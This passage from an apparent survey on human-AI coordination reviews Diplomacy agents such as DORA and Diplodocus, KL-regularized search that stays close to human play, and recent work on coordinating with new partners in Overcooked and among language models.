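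In the two-player variant, France against Austria, top human players were invited to practise against DORA as much as they liked and then play counted games. DORA scored 87 per cent over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria, which is the easier side.

DORA beat human experts but was still easy to exploit. An opponent trained against a fixed copy of DORA won 90.5 per cent of games, or 85.8 per cent when DORA also searched for missing actions during play. The minimax guarantee applies only to an exact equilibrium, and DORA was far from one. Still, human experts did not find its weaknesses despite unlimited practice.

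In the seven-player game, one copy of an agent played with six copies of another. Equally strong players would average 14.3 per cent of the points each. SearchBot is an earlier program that adds search to networks trained on human games. The "human-start agent" started with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play.

| Single player | Six others | Single player's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
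| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1 |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5 |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2 |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3 |
| SearchBot | Human-start agent | 0.5 |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2 |

SearchBot did far worse among six copies of DORA than DORA did among six copies of SearchBot, so DORA is not simply a weak player. But two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed also did badly together. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria. "Equilibria" may be too strong a word for approximate policies, given how exploitable DORA was with two players, but the scores show that the runs had become incompatible.

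The human-start agent did much better among the human-like SearchBots than DORA did. Its best version kept choosing from actions that the human-trained network proposed, and its training stopped early, so it could not drift far from human play. An earlier program did drift. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate more than 150,000 human games and then improved it by self-play. Later work describes a breakdown in cooperation after the self-play stage. Starting from human play is therefore not always enough to keep an agent compatible with people.

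No people took part in the seven-player tests with DORA. SearchBot plays in a human-like style, but it might not react to an unfamiliar ally as people would.

### Search and learning that stay close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put the restraint into the objective. Let $\tau_i$ be a policy cloned from human games. Player $i$ maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the clone:

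$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)=\sum_a\pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. A very large weight returns the clone, and a weight of zero returns an ordinary reward maximiser. For fixed play by the others, the solution is

$$\pi_i(a)\propto\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\alpha},$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$. The player thus starts from the human frequencies and shifts towards actions that earn more. If the clone chose every action equally often, this would be a quantal response with rationality parameter $1/\alpha$.

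If people in the matching game choose A 90 per cent of the time, a clone matches a person in 82 per cent of games. With $\alpha=0.5$, the penalised game has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose A 98 per cent of the time, and an agent that plays this way matches a person in 89 per cent of games. With $\alpha=0.1$, there is also an equilibrium in which both players almost always choose B, and an agent that played it would match a person in only 10 per cent of games. The weight $\alpha$ therefore has to be large enough to remove the B equilibrium but small enough for the agent to improve on imitation.

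In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues combined this objective with one-turn search. With a weight of 0.1, their agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone, but scored 1.4 times as much in games with six clones. With a weight of 0.001, it beat unpenalised search by about 5 per cent in score and about 6 per cent in prediction. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders, and the human-start agent predicted 37.8 per cent.

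They also drew players at random from a pool of eight agents. The penalised agent averaged 32.9 per cent of the points, unpenalised search 31.3 and the clone 7.9. The penalised agent's lead over unpenalised search is only about 1.6 standard errors, so this test shows that search greatly improves on imitation but gives little evidence on whether the penalty raises the agent's score.

In chess and Go, a policy cloned from human games can serve as the starting point for tree search. The search then already works much like maximising reward with a penalty for departing from the clone. Because good players look ahead, adding search also predicts their moves slightly better than the clone alone. It raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent for Go professionals, and from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for chess players rated around 1900. At suitable settings, the program with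 search also won more than 85 per cent of its games against the clone.

Winning at Go does not require human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites the Go program that DeepMind trained by self-play alone in 2017 as an example of what the minimax guarantee makes possible. Imitation of strong players had produced Go programs of only middling expert strength. A cooperative game with free communication is at the other extreme, since an agent trained from scratch would almost certainly never end up speaking English.

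The program Diplodocus extends the penalised objective in two ways. It replaces the single weight with a range of weights, because some people keep to familiar play more than others. It also uses the objective throughout self-play training rather than only when searching for a move. Diplodocus uses the whole range of weights to predict other players' moves but a low weight to choose its own. Its policy is therefore closer to a best response to human-like players than to an imitation of them.

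Two versions of the program entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and the players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of all 48 participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third under a rating model that accounts for opponents' strength.

This result is the strongest evidence with real people in a game that mixes cooperation and conflict. It supports the combination of imitation, search and self-play as a whole, but the ranking alone can't show how much the penalty contributed. The ranking also doesn't show that Diplodocus was a good ally, because a Diplomacy player can score well by cooperating or by betraying a partner at the right moment.

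### New kitchens, new partners and language models

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each Overcooked kitchen, and suspected that self-play across many kitchens might force agents to learn more general behavior. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that researchers have since tried this and that it improved results with new people and in new kitchens. Some of the original failure may therefore have come from training in a single layout rather than from self-play itself. Zhang and Liang vary partners and kitchens together, and their method scored best among those they compared.

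In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also find that training with varied partners is often not enough to prepare an agent for strangers. Their method blocks some states during training, which creates virtual variants of a task and a wider range of imperfect partners. They report better results with unseen partners, including people. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) reward agents for attending to the same conspicuous objects, since a stranger can see those objects too. They report that this works better with unknown partners than methods that only discourage arbitrary conventions.

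These methods make progress, but it is hard to say how much because the tests are narrow. An agent that does well with the same few cloned models of human players in the same few kitchens may have adapted to the test. *BCR-DRL* (2024) still used the clones from Carroll and colleagues in three of the original kitchens, and the human study in *CooT* (2025) compared seven agents in three layouts.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that frontier language models struggled to coordinate in very simple games, each designed to isolate one difficulty. They struggled even though language models seem better placed to coordinate, having learned many human conventions from human writing. The models had only general-purpose software support, since separately developed agents are unlikely to share anything more specialised. They struggled mainly because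 they had a limited understanding of the coordination problem and reasoned poorly about what a partner believes.

The models also made poor use of the meaning of words. Names give strangers something to coordinate on, unlike the unlabelled levers in Hu and colleagues' game. For example, two people who have lost each other in a city may both head for its best-known landmark. As of 2026, even agents that learned from human text therefore still have difficulty working with unfamiliar partners, at least when those partners are other agents. Pairing the same models with people would be a separate test, because a person might adapt to a model's habits, as the participants in Overcooked did.
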